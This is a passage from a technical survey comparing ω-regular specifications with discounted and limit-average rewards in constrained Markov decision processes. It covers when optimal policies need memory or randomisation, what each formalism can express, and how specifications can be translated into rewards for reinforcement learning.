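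| Action | Pr(reach target 1) | Pr(reach target 2) |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| a₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The controller can maximise the first probability while keeping the second at 0.25 or more by choosing a₁ and a₃ with probability 1/2 each, which gives 0.55 and 0.25.

The general proof uses the fact that the combinations of probabilities that stationary policies can achieve form a convex set. If another policy achieved a combination outside this set, then for some non-negative weights on the targets, its weighted sum of probabilities would be higher than that of every stationary policy. But maximizing a weighted sum like this is an unconstrained problem with an ordinary reward, received once on arrival at a target, and such a problem has an optimal stationary policy. So no policy can achieve a combination outside the set.

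When only reaching a target counts, a run that stays elsewhere forever contributes nothing, so the controller gains nothing by stopping for good along the way. But when avoiding a forbidden state also counts, a run can satisfy that constraint by staying in the start state forever. The controller may then benefit from staying there in some runs and leaving in others, which requires it to remember its choice.

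### Earlier results on several specifications

Etessami and colleagues already knew that ω-regular specifications can require both memory and randomisation. In their example, each of two labels, P₁ and P₂, must recur infinitely often with positive probability. At a state labelled P₁, one action returns the process to P₁ and the other moves it permanently to P₂. If a stationary policy takes the second action with positive probability, almost every run eventually leaves P₁, so "P₁ infinitely often" has probability 0. A controller with memory can toss a fair coin on its first visit to P₁ to decide whether to stay forever or leave, which satisfies each specification with probability 1/2.

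Their algorithm decides whether some policy can satisfy any number of ω-regular specifications φ₁, …, φ_k with probabilities of at least r₁, …, r_k, respectively. Wagner and colleagues consider the case of two specifications and maximize one of the thresholds. The algorithm builds the product of the MDP with automata for all the specifications. For each set R of specifications, it finds product states from which the controller can satisfy everything in R with probability one. It then gives those states a new action that leads to a new state s_R with no exit. Satisfying φᵢ becomes equivalent to reaching some s_R where R contains φᵢ.

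This leaves a reachability problem that a stationary policy can solve, and a linear program finds that policy. In the original MDP, taking the added action means switching permanently to a policy that satisfies R. The controller needs memory so that it never switches back.

The variables of the linear program are expected numbers of visits. With discounted reward, the corresponding quantities are always finite because γ < 1. Without discounting, a policy may stay in some set of states forever, which can make an expected number of visits infinite. Etessami and colleagues therefore first remove all states from which the process cannot reach any target. They then show that they need only consider policies that have a positive chance of reaching a target from every remaining state.

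The whole procedure takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. If the specifications are LTL formulas, the time is doubly exponential in their length, which is also the worst case for a single formula. If every threshold is "probability one" or "positive probability", graph algorithms can replace the linear program.

Computing the whole trade-off between specifications is harder. Even for two reachability targets in an MDP with n states, the boundary of the achievable set can have about n^(log n) corners, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. Etessami and colleagues show how to approximate the boundary to within a factor of 1 + ε in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and 1/ε. A constrained problem with a fixed p needs only one point on this boundary.

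These results show that finite memory suffices and that one can compute a policy efficiently. For planning with a known model, Wagner and colleagues also describe precisely how simple an optimal policy can be.

### A linear program over components

Wagner and colleagues work with the product of the MDP and two automata, one for L and one for L′. They divide the product into maximal end components, which are end components not contained in any larger one. These never overlap, because the union of two that shared a state would be a larger end component. Each state outside all of them counts as its own component, in which a run cannot stay.

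Almost every run eventually stays in one maximal end component. If that component contains an accepting end component for L, the controller can steer to it and then choose at random among its permitted actions for ever, which satisfies L with probability one. The same holds for L′. If some end component is accepting for both automata, the controller can satisfy both specifications at once. The details of movement inside a component therefore don't matter, and the linear program needs only these variables for each component C:

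- x(C,L) and x(C,L′), the probabilities of staying in C for ever with the aim of satisfying L or L′;
- x(v,a), the expected number of times the run leaves C through action a in state v.

For each component there is one flow equation, which requires a run to stay or leave as often as it arrives:

x(C,L) + x(C,L′) + Σ x(v,a) over the exits of C = start(C) + Σ P(C|v,a)·x(v,a) over the exits of other components

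Here start(C) is 1 if the run starts in C and 0 otherwise, and P(C|v,a) is the probability that a run leaving through (v,a) arrives in C. The objective sums the probabilities of staying where L can hold, and the constraint requires the corresponding sum for L′ to be at least p. If C has an end component that is accepting for both, its two variables count towards both sums.

The program resembles Hordijk and Kallenberg's for multichain rewards, which also separates travelling from settling. But theirs needs balance equations for the states where the controller settles, because the reward depends on how much time the process spends in each state. For an ω-regular specification, only the set of states that the process visits infinitely often matters.

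In one version of the program, Wagner and colleagues treat the components as a graph without cycles, so that a run uses each exit at most once and x(v,a) is a probability. In some MDPs, however, the graph has cycles. Suppose the only exit from C₁ leads to C₂ or to a trap, with probability 1/2 each, and the only exit from C₂ leads to C₁ or the trap with the same probabilities. A run can then move between C₁ and C₂ several times. Their other version covers this case by using expected numbers of departures. These numbers are finite because the probability of returning is always below 1. If the controller could return with certainty, the components would be part of a larger end component.

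In the two-state example, the whole product is one end component. It is accepting for L, and the loop at s₀ is accepting for L′, but no end component is accepting for both. The program reduces to maximising x(C,L) subject to x(C,L) + x(C,L′) = 1 and x(C,L′) ≥ 0.9, so the optimum is 0.1. More generally, if the whole product is an end component and the problem is feasible with p > 0, the optimum is 1 if some end component is accepting for both specifications, 1 − p if some are accepting for L and others for L′ but none for both, and 0 if none is accepting for L.

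### An example with five components

Wagner and colleagues work through a product with five components and a threshold of p = 0.9:

| Component | A run that stays can satisfy | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ (start) | neither | a: to C₂ with probability 3/4, to C₃ with 1/4; b: to C₄ |
| C₂ | L and L′ | to C₄ |
| C₃ | neither | none |
| C₄ | L′ only | to C₅ |
| C₅ | L only | none |

The constraint allows at most 10% of runs to end outside C₂ and C₄. Under action a, three runs end in C₂ and satisfy L for every run that ends in C₃. Moving a run from C₄ to C₅ also adds one violation, but makes only that one run satisfy L. So the controller should use the whole allowance on action a, which it takes with probability 0.4. Then 30% of runs end in C₂, 10% in C₃ and 60% in C₄, so L has probability 0.3 and L′ has probability 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9.

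The solution is a mixture of two simpler policies. The first, with weight 0.4, takes a and then stays in C₂ or C₃. The second, with weight 0.6, takes b and then stays in C₄. On its own, the first is infeasible because it satisfies L′ with probability only 0.75. The second satisfies L′ with probability one but never satisfies L.

This example illustrates the method but does not show that a mixture is necessary. Both actions leave the start state for good, so a stationary policy that takes action a there with probability 0.4 does equally well.

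The mixture becomes necessary if action a leads to C₂ with probability only 1/4 and to C₃ with probability 3/4. Action a then causes three violations for each success, so it is better to send every run to C₄ and let 10% move on to C₅, for a value of 0.1. A stationary policy cannot do this. To satisfy L′ in C₄, a run has to keep visiting the state with the exit, and if the policy takes the exit with positive probability, almost every run leaves. The best feasible stationary policy therefore takes a at the start with probability 0.1/0.75 ≈ 0.133 and never takes the exit from C₄, which gives a value of about 0.033.

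### Two stationary policies are enough

Wagner and colleagues prove that every feasible problem has an optimal policy that mixes two stationary policies on the product MDP. They count positive variables, as in the proof for discounted reward. If the process can reach n components, the program has n flow equations and one constraint, so some optimal solution has at most n + 1 positive variables. Each component must have at least one, so at most one component has two.

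Without the constraint, each vertex of the feasible set has exactly one positive variable for each component the run reaches. The vertex therefore describes a plan that, in each of these components, stays and satisfies L, stays and satisfies L′, or leaves through one particular exit. A stationary policy can carry out this plan. For example, to leave through action a in state v, until it reaches v it chooses at random among the actions that keep it inside the component, and at v it takes a. The constraint cuts the feasible set with a plane, so an optimal solution lies either at one of these vertices or on an edge between two of them. Its position on the edge gives the weights for mixing the two plans.

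When L′ must hold with probability one (p = 1), a single stationary policy on the product is enough. This follows from the result on mixtures, because if a mixture satisfies L′ with probability one, so does each policy it draws with positive probability. Both policies are then feasible, and the one more likely to satisfy L does at least as well as the mixture. In the two-state example with p = 1, this policy is "always b".

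The two policies in a mixture may themselves have to randomise. In another example from Wagner and colleagues, the controller repeatedly chooses between visiting s₁ and visiting s₂. The objective is to visit s₁ infinitely often, and the constraint is to visit s₂ infinitely often with probability at least p. A deterministic stationary policy visits only one of these states, so a mixture of such policies that meets the constraint achieves the objective with probability at most 1 − p. A stationary policy that tosses a coin at each choice visits both states infinitely often with probability one.

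The controller can replace these coin tosses with one bit of memory that records which of the two it visited last, and always head for the other. Wagner and colleagues prove that, once the state includes such a bit, a mixture of two deterministic stationary policies is optimal for any problem of this kind, where both specifications ask for a set of states to recur. When p = 1, one deterministic policy with this extra bit is enough. The classes of policy that always contain an optimum, if the problem is feasible, are then as follows:

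| Constrained problem | Randomised stationary policies | Mixtures of deterministic stationary policies |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | yes | yes |
| Limit-average reward, unichain | yes | yes |
| Limit-average reward, multichain | no | yes |
| Reaching states without exit | yes | yes |
| Reaching some states without exit, avoiding others | no | yes |
| Visiting two sets infinitely often | no | with one extra bit |

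Mixtures of a few policies also suffice for objectives other than ω-regular specifications. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, consider any d payoffs whose expected values are finite under every policy. They prove that mixing at most d + 1 deterministic policies, which may use memory, attains every achievable combination of expected values. An optimal combination lies on the boundary of the achievable set, where d policies are enough, so two policies are again enough for one objective and one constraint.

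### Is it acceptable to draw lots?

Wagner and colleagues call it a "philosophical peculiarity" that an optimal policy may choose at random between a safer course and one that serves the objective better, then follow that choice forever. In the two-state example, one run in ten follows "always a", which is certain to violate the constraint. Anyone who inspected the controller's memory after the draw could see that the violation was coming and that switching to "always b" would still satisfy L′.

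The difficulty remains if the controller makes its random choice later. By Kuhn's theorem, as Main and Randour recall, a controller with memory can replace a single random draw at the start with random choices along the way, without changing the probability of any set of runs. The first-step version above, in which the controller takes a with probability 0.1 and then repeats itself, already does this. Every optimal policy violates L′ in 10% of runs, and by Lévy's law the probability of satisfying L′, given what has happened so far, tends to 0 on each of them. In these runs, an optimal controller therefore reaches a point where it is almost certain to violate L′ and continues anyway, whether or not it randomized at the start.

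For specifications of infinite runs, applying the threshold throughout the run, so that the probability of L′ given the history never falls below 0.9, amounts to requiring p = 1. If the conditional probability never falls below 0.9, it can't tend to 0, so by Lévy's law L′ holds with probability one. The same is true for any positive threshold, even 0.01, so no threshold applied this way allows a positive probability of failure. In MDPs where chance alone can make L′ impossible, no policy meets this requirement.

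How objectionable a random draw is also depends on whether it will be repeated. Main and Randour describe a commuter who wants to arrive on time with a probability above 90% and to travel for less than 27 minutes on average. The train is fast but a strike may delay it, and the bicycle is slow but reliable. No deterministic plan meets both goals, but the commuter can meet them by choosing at random between always waiting for the train and giving up on it after two attempts. Most people would probably find nothing wrong with this, because the commuter can draw again the next day and the results average out, whereas a controller with an infinite run draws only once.

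Averaging is still possible across many controllers. An operator who only needs a 90% success rate across 1,000 robots could even assign exactly 100 of them to the riskier course without randomizing. But if the threshold is a promise to each robot's user, p = 1 is the more suitable constraint.

Some researchers rule out randomisation from the start. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and colleagues (2022) look for a deterministic policy that maximises one reward from every state subject to a probabilistic constraint on another. They consider this a natural requirement for safety-critical robots, but note that the problem is hard and that requiring both determinism and optimality from every state can make learning unstable.

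For constraints on accumulated rewards, ruling out randomisation also makes planning harder. McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives polynomial-time approximations for several types of constraint, including those that must hold with probability one or throughout the run. Exact solutions are generally intractable. McMahan notes that even a single constraint makes it NP-hard to find an optimal deterministic policy. Allowing randomisation removes this hardness only for constraints on expected values.

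For ω-regular specifications, the almost-sure constraint is no harder to solve than the others, since the same linear program with p = 1 runs in time polynomial in the size of the product. But it lowers the value of the objective. In the two-state example, raising p from 0.9 to 1 reduces the best probability of satisfying L from 0.1 to 0.

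## What can each formalism express that the other cannot?

One formalism can be "more expressive" than another in three ways: it can define more sets of runs, rank policies in more ways, or pose problems that require more complex policies. For runs and rankings, neither formalism can express everything the other can. With discounted or unichain limit-average reward, a stationary policy can solve any feasible constrained problem, whereas an ω-regular constraint may require memory. Without the unichain assumption, a limit-average constraint can require even more memory than an ω-regular one.

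### Which sets of runs can each single out?

An ω-regular specification accepts some runs and rejects the rest. A reward gives each run a number, and a threshold on that number also divides the runs into two sets. For example, "★ in at least 10% of steps" accepts a run if the lim inf of the fraction of steps so far with ★ is at least 0.1. No finite automaton can recognise the set of runs that meet this condition.

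To prove this, suppose that a deterministic Rabin automaton with n states could. Call a step without ★ a blank, and consider a sequence that repeats the following block forever: n copies of "★, blank", then 8n more blanks. Each block has n ★s in 10n steps, so the share is exactly 10% and the automaton accepts. While reading the first n of the 8n blanks, the automaton passes through n + 1 states, counting the one it starts in, so it must visit some state twice. The blanks between these two visits take the automaton round a loop. Insert them a second time in every block. The automaton goes round the loop once more and continues as before, so it visits the same states infinitely often and still accepts. But each block now has n ★s in at least 10n + 1 steps, so the share is below 10% and the automaton should have rejected the sequence.

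Computer scientists call this technique pumping. The sequences in this proof can all occur in the two-state example, where two ★s are never adjacent.

Conversely, no threshold on the share of ★ can express "★ infinitely often", because a run in which ★ recurs forever can have a share of 0, the same as a run without ★.

Letting the reward depend on finite memory does not help. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads the run and outputs a reward at each step, which may depend on the automaton's state. Suppose that some reward machine gives a limit-average reward of at least η exactly when ★ occurs infinitely often. If the machine reads only blanks for long enough, it eventually repeats a cycle of states. The average reward on this cycle must be below η, because a run that stays on it forever has only finitely many ★s. There are finitely many such cycles, so for some δ > 0, all their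 averages are at most η − δ. In a run with infinitely many ★s and ever longer gaps between them, the machine spends almost all its time on these cycles. The run's limit average is therefore at most η − δ, which contradicts the assumption.

A threshold η on discounted reward cannot express □◇★ because late steps have so little weight. A sequence of n blanks followed by ★ forever satisfies □◇★ for every n. As n grows, its discounted reward approaches that of the all-blank sequence. So if the reward is at least η for every n, it is also at least η for the all-blank sequence, which violates □◇★.

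In *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages*, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2010) study such thresholds for weighted automata, which assign a number to every infinite sequence. A deterministic weighted automaton is essentially a reward machine. They prove that thresholds on a limit average or a discounted sum can define sets that are not ω-regular. They also cite their earlier examples of ω-regular sets that no such threshold can define, even if the automaton is nondeterministic.

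One limit-average example is the set of sequences in which a given label has a long-run share of 1. For every ε > 0, there is a step after which the label's running share stays above 1 − ε. This condition alternates between "for every" and "there is" once more than "for every step there is a later ★" does. The Borel hierarchy classifies sets of sequences by this kind of complexity, and this set is too high in the hierarchy to be ω-regular.

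For discounted sums, the proof covers every rational γ between 1/2 and 1. At γ = 0.9, for example, it shows that the set of sequences in which the discounted share of ★ is at least 10% is not ω-regular. The proof constructs a sequence that, after any number of steps, could still be continued so that the share reaches the threshold or falls short of it. An automaton would have to track how much ★ is still missing relative to the weight of the remaining steps. This ratio is different after every step, so a finite number of states is not enough.

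The threshold matters a great deal in these examples. Chatterjee and colleagues call a threshold isolated if, for some ε > 0, no sequence has a value within ε of it. They prove that an isolated threshold on a discounted sum, or on the limit average of a deterministic automaton, always defines an ω-regular set:

- With discounted reward, the remaining steps eventually have too little weight to carry the value across the gap. At γ = 0.9, with rewards between 0 and 1, all steps after the first 66 together add less than 0.01 to the discounted sum (without the factor 1 − γ), so for ε = 0.01 the first 66 steps decide the outcome.
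- With limit-average reward, the automaton eventually stays in one strongly connected part of its graph, where it can get from any state to any other. The possible averages in each part fill a whole interval, from the lowest average on a cycle to the highest. An isolated threshold lies outside all these intervals, so the part where the automaton stays decides the outcome.

In the two-state example, every share of ★ from 0 to 1/2 occurs on some run, so a threshold of 10% is not isolated. If the robot that chooses between two one-way doors earns 1 per step in the left room and 0 in the right, a threshold of 1/2 is isolated and means "the robot ends up in the left room". Isolated thresholds are also robust, since sufficiently small changes to the rewards don't change which sequences are accepted.

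### Which rankings of policies can each produce?

Constrained MDPs usually bound expected values, so the way an objective ranks policies matters for them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a task as a ranking of all policies rather than as one optimal policy, because a learning algorithm rarely finds the optimum in a complex environment, so the objective also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. If a task were only a deterministic stationary policy to be made optimal, a reward could always express it, for example by giving 1 for each action the policy would choose and 0 for any other.

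*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms by the rankings of stationary policies they can produce. Four of its examples show differences in what the formalisms discussed here can express. The rewards in the table can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier steps.

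| Desired ranking | Discounted reward | Limit-average reward | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 > always action 2 > always action 3, in a single state | yes | yes | no |
| Never leaving a state > leaving it for good with any positive probability, all such policies being equal | no | yes | yes |
| Upper route > lower route, where both lead to the same final state | yes | no | yes |
| Different actions in two alternating states > the same action in both | no | no | yes |

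LTL cannot put the three single-action policies in strict order because each policy produces one run, which either satisfies a formula or does not, so a formula can divide them into at most two groups. Limit-average reward cannot distinguish the two routes because they differ only in their first steps.

A reward value is a linear function of the occupation measure. With discounting, this measure changes continuously with the action probabilities, so the value does too. An acceptance probability, however, can jump when the probability of an action reaches 0. In the example about leaving a state, if the controller leaves with probability α at each step, "never leave" has probability 1 at α = 0 and probability 0 for every α > 0. By continuity, a discounted reward that gives all policies with α > 0 the same value must also give that value to the policy with α = 0.

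Limit-average reward can produce this jump with a reward of 1 for each step in the start state, but only because the MDP is multichain. In a unichain MDP, the long-run shares also change continuously with the policy. The two-state example is unichain, and its probability of satisfying □◇★ is 0 at q = 0 and 1 for every q > 0. Therefore, no limit-average reward on its states and actions can rank all policies with q > 0 equally and above q = 0.

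The long-run share of ★ rises with q. A stationary policy satisfies the LTL formula ○★ ("★ at the next step") with probability q, so the formula ranks stationary policies in the same order. But the two objectives disagree about policies with memory. A controller that takes a once and then b forever satisfies ○★ with probability 1, although its long-run share of ★ is 0.

Subramani and colleagues consider only stationary policies, and note that many of their results, but not all, carry over to policies with memory. One result that does not carry over is their proof that two stationary policies with the same occupation measure produce every run with the same probabilities. Because of this result, a separate discounted reward for each transition is enough to tell any two stationary policies apart, unless they differ only in states that neither visits. A suitable function of these rewards can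 reproduce any LTL ranking of stationary policies.

With memory, this is no longer true. In the earlier discounted example, taking a once and then b forever has the same occupation measure as a stationary policy that produces infinitely many ★s. So no function of discounted rewards with the same γ can distinguish the two policies, however many rewards it uses, but the formula for "exactly one ★" can.

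### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

The table's last example comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. Abel and colleagues define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable deterministic policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of finite runs. For each definition, they find tasks that no Markov reward can express.

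Suppose that an MDP alternates between two states whatever the controller does, and that there are two actions. Write π₁₂ for the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and so on. The acceptable policies are π₁₂ and π₂₁, which use a different action in each state. Together, these two policies use each action in each state exactly as much as π₁₁ and π₂₂ do, so under any reward

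J(π₁₂) + J(π₂₁) = J(π₁₁) + J(π₂₂)

If both acceptable policies are optimal, the other two policies must also be optimal. The equation also holds for limit-average reward. LTL can express the task by requiring the first two actions to differ, and a reward machine can express it by storing the last action and giving a reward of 1 whenever the next action is different.

A more natural task of this kind is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward can make all four better than every other policy. An automaton that remembers the previous move can easily check the requirement.

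Abel and colleagues also give an example in which two policies differ only in the action they choose in a state that the process never reaches, and only one of them is acceptable. ω-regular specifications can't distinguish these policies any better than rewards can, because both policies produce the same runs.

For a known MDP, linear programming can find a suitable reward or show that none exists, in polynomial time. Abel and colleagues tested this on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in MDPs with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several MDPs but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who does not know the transition probabilities may therefore be unable to choose a suitable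 reward.

### What thresholds add

Thresholds on several rewards can express tasks that a single reward cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a policy acceptable if it meets a threshold on each of several discounted rewards, which is the feasibility condition of a constrained MDP. For the task with two alternating states, it is enough to require that action 2 take up 20% to 80% of discounted time. At γ = 0.9, its share is about 47% under π₁₂ and 53% under π₂₁, but 0% under π₁₁ and 100% under π₂₂.

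Miura's general result uses the fact that each threshold keeps only the occupation measures on one side of a plane. Suitable thresholds therefore exist exactly when no unacceptable policy's occupation measure is a weighted average of those of the acceptable policies. The occupation measure of a deterministic policy is a vertex of the set of all occupation measures, so it is never a weighted average of others. Thresholds can therefore separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no policy in one group has the same occupation measure as a policy in the other.

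However, the proof may use up to one reward for each unacceptable policy, and the number of such policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. The thresholds also allow randomised policies that the designer may not want. In the example, choosing each action with probability 1/2 in both states meets both thresholds, but the first two actions are then the same in half of all runs.

Skalse and Abate prove a corresponding result for rankings. If a rule ranks policies by several discounted rewards, a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if some fixed weighted sum of those rewards does. They apply this to a constrained problem with a threshold on a second reward. Feasible policies rank above infeasible ones, feasible policies rank by the main reward, and infeasible policies rank by how close they come to the threshold. No single reward produces this ranking unless the two rewards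 rank all policies identically, no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy meets it.

In the two-state example, the occupation measures of the policies lie on a line, so a policy's value under any single reward rises steadily with the share of ★, falls steadily or stays constant. The constrained ranking rises until the share reaches 10%, then places every policy with a larger share below all the feasible ones, so no single reward can reproduce it.

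Thresholds on probabilities can also express aims that no single reward or ω-regular specification can. Subramani and colleagues consider a controller that chooses once between two runs, A and B, and should give A probability at least 1/2, with no credit for more. A single reward or ω-regular specification assigns a number to each run and ranks policies by the expected value of that number. Always choosing A must rank above always choosing B, so A must have the higher number. But always choosing A must also rank equal to a fair coin toss between them, so A and B must have the same number. No assignment of numbers satisfies both requirements.

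### Are these reasonable goals?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can represent all goals and purposes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which preferences make it true. They consider preferences between probability distributions over finite histories and require the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. A fifth axiom, about time, requires that adding the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

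They proved, and checked in the proof assistant Lean, that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward represents them, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

This explains both kinds of failure that Abel and colleagues found. Preferring one of two policies that differ only in an unreachable state violates an assumption of the theorem, because both policies produce the same histories. The task with two alternating states violates the fifth axiom, because the better action in the second state depends on the action in the first, and multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 can't reverse a preference. This second failure seems to come more from how the designer describes the state than from an unreasonable goal, since a Markov reward can express the task once the state includes the previous action.

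Constraints are harder to accommodate. Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that constrained MDPs can violate independence and continuity. The two-state example, with limit-average reward and a cap of 10% on the expected share of ★, does so too:

- Independence requires that a preference between two options survive when both are mixed in the same proportions with a third. "Always b" is better than "always a", which breaks the cap. But if each is followed in 20% of runs and "always b" in the other 80%, the order reverses. The mixture with "always a" now reaches a share of exactly 10%, while the other has no ★s.
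- Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C be exactly as good as B. Let A be the optimal mixture with a share of 10%, B "always b" and C "always a". Adding any amount of C to A breaks the cap and makes the result worse than B, while A alone is better than B.

Extra memory does not remove these violations, because they come from averaging over runs rather than from missing information about the past. Whether they count against the goal is debatable. An operator who caps a fleet's total emissions wants this averaging, and Subramani and colleagues leave open whether goals that violate the axioms are unreasonable or the axioms are too strict.

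A single ω-regular objective satisfies independence and continuity because its value is the expectation of a number that is 1 on accepted runs and 0 on all others. Adding a threshold on a second acceptance probability breaks both axioms, as a reward constraint does. The theorem does not cover objectives such as □◇★, because it starts from preferences over finite histories and no finite history determines whether ★ occurs infinitely often.

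### Which policies can be optimal?

Without constraints, neither formalism needs randomisation. For a reward on states and actions, some deterministic stationary policy on the MDP is optimal. For a single ω-regular objective, the same is true on the product MDP.

One can construct such a policy from an accepting end component and a state g in it that the automaton must visit infinitely often. In every state of the component, the policy chooses a permitted action that has a positive probability of bringing the process closer to g. The process then stays in the component and returns to g infinitely often with probability one, so the automaton accepts.

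If accepting components overlap, we can number them and have the policy in each state follow the lowest-numbered component containing that state. The number never increases along a run, so the policy eventually follows one component forever. Outside these components, the policy needs to maximize the probability of reaching one of them. This is an ordinary reward problem with a single reward on arrival, and it has a deterministic stationary solution.

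A constraint can make randomisation necessary, as in an example from Wagner and colleagues. The controller should reach a target state and avoid an unsafe one. It has two actions at the start:

- Action a is always safe and reaches the target with probability 0.5.
- Action b leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.4, but is more likely than a to reach the target safely.

If the designer combines both requirements into one specification, "reach the target and never enter an unsafe state", the optimal policy takes b. This policy is unsafe in 40% of runs, although it raises the share of successful runs by at most 10 percentage points. Under a single acceptance probability, an unsafe run counts the same as a safe run that misses the target.

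Wagner and colleagues instead maximise the probability of reaching the target while keeping the probability of staying safe at or above 0.9. If the controller takes b with probability β, the run is unsafe with probability 0.4β. This must not exceed 0.1, so the optimal policy takes b with probability 1/4. If every safe run that takes b reaches the target, the probability of success is 0.75 · 0.5 + 0.25 · 0.6 = 0.525, compared with 0.5 for a alone.

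No deterministic policy can do this, even with memory, because the choice comes at the first step, before there is anything to remember. So no single ω-regular specification can have this policy as its only optimum, since some deterministic policy would also be optimal. For the same reason, as shown earlier, no single reward can replace a constrained reward problem whose solution must randomise.

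A stationary policy is enough in this example because the controller chooses only once. When the controller keeps returning to the same choice, as in the two-state example with □◇★ and its complement, by the 0–1 argument no stationary policy can reach the optimum.

Even so, a controller for an ω-regular problem never needs to remember more than the automata's states and one random draw, which takes finite memory. Limit-average constraints on individual runs can require unlimited memory. In the earlier MDP with the actions "stay" and "switch", for example, a controller needs unlimited memory to keep two averages at 1/2 on the same run. This gives a second proof that thresholds on averages can define sets that are not ω-regular, because if the set of runs that meet both thresholds were ω-regular, a controller with finite memory could produce such runs with probability one.

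## Can an ω-regular problem be rewritten as a reward problem?

With discounted reward, no single translation works for all transition probabilities, even if the specification is only to reach a target. With limit-average reward a translation exists, but the reward needs memory, possibly an exponential amount, and the product MDP is in general multichain. If there is also a constraint, it must be translated jointly with the objective, because separate translations can conflict.

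The question matters because most ready-made planning and learning methods maximise rewards. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines a translation that takes the states, actions, start state, labels and specification, and produces rewards. It may not use the transition probabilities P, because a learning algorithm has no access to them. The translation is optimality-preserving if, for every P, each policy that is optimal for the rewards is also optimal for the specification. A policy that is optimal for the specification need not be optimal for the rewards.

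### Why discounting fails

Suppose the specification is to reach a target, and the controller receives a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by γ = 0.99 per step. One route succeeds with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. If the first route is 12 steps longer, the extra discounting reduces its value to 0.9 · 0.99¹² ≈ 0.798, relative to 0.8 for the second, so the controller takes the route that is less likely to reach the target.

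Alur and colleagues prove that a different reward would not help, using an MDP in which the controller chooses once between two actions. One action leads directly to the target with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The other leads to a waiting state, where the process stays with probability w at each step and otherwise moves to the target.

Suppose a translation fixes a discounted reward that does not depend on p or w. If p = w = 1, the direct action always succeeds and the waiting never ends, so the direct action must earn more than waiting by some margin ε > 0. Because of discounting, there is a number of steps t after which all remaining rewards together can change a value by at most ε/2. If p and w are then lowered slightly, with w still so close to 1 that the waiting almost certainly lasts longer than t steps, the direct action still earns more. But waiting now reaches the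 target with probability one, because every wait eventually ends, whereas the direct action succeeds only with probability p < 1. Maximizing the reward therefore leads to the wrong policy.

The proof does not depend on the number of memory states used to define the reward, so it also covers rewards that depend on the whole history. A small change to the proof gives the same result for safety specifications.

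### Parameters that depend on the MDP

If P is known, a large enough γ solves the problem. For the two routes above, γ = 0.991 is enough, but if the better route were 1,000 steps longer, γ would have to exceed 0.99988. A reachability problem on a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and as γ approaches 1, the discounted value of each approaches its probability of reaching the target. Once discounting lowers the best policy's value by less than its lead over the suboptimal ones, a policy that maximizes discounted value also maximizes the probability of reaching the target, but the γ required for this depends on P.

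Several earlier translations for general ω-regular specifications have a parameter of this kind. The first attempt, by Sadigh and colleagues in 2014, took rewards directly from a deterministic Rabin automaton. For a pair (Gᵢ, Bᵢ), the controller earned a positive reward for visiting Gᵢ and a negative reward for visiting Bᵢ. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found two flaws in this approach.

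One is that the designer has to choose a Rabin pair in advance. In their example, a robot on a grid of four cells should settle in either of two good cells and never enter a bad one. It can rest or move in a random direction. The first move always leads to a good cell, so a robot that moves once and then rests succeeds with probability one. But each pair rewards only one of the good cells. A robot that lands in the other has to keep moving, and may enter the bad cell. If both directions are equally likely, the robot's overall probability of success is only 2/3.

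The other flaw is that average reward measures how often the automaton accepts, whereas the specification only requires it to accept infinitely often. A policy that guarantees an accepting transition every ten steps always satisfies the specification but has an average reward of 0.1. A policy that takes an accepting transition at every step in half of its runs, and none in the rest, has an average reward of 0.5, although it satisfies the specification with probability only 0.5.

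Hahn and colleagues instead use a Büchi automaton, which accepts a sequence if it takes certain accepting transitions infinitely often. Deterministic Büchi automata can't recognise every ω-regular specification, so their automaton allows at most one guess about how the run will continue, which the controller makes as an extra action. They then add a sink state, which the process enters with probability 1 − ζ after each accepting transition. The controller maximises the probability of reaching the sink.

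A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1, however rare those transitions are. A run with only k of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which for k = 20 is 0.88 at ζ = 0.9 and 0.02 at ζ = 0.999. The probability of reaching the sink therefore overstates the probability of acceptance, but the error vanishes as ζ approaches 1. For ζ above some threshold, a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching the sink also maximizes the probability of acceptance.

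The threshold again depends on P. If some policy satisfies the specification with probability one, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, but in practice a small ζ can mislead a learning program. In one of the paper's experiments, one action led through a long chain of accepting transitions to a rejecting component, and the other led to an accepting component. At small ζ the program estimated the same value for both actions and chose between them at random, so it succeeded half the time. Its estimate for the first action reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

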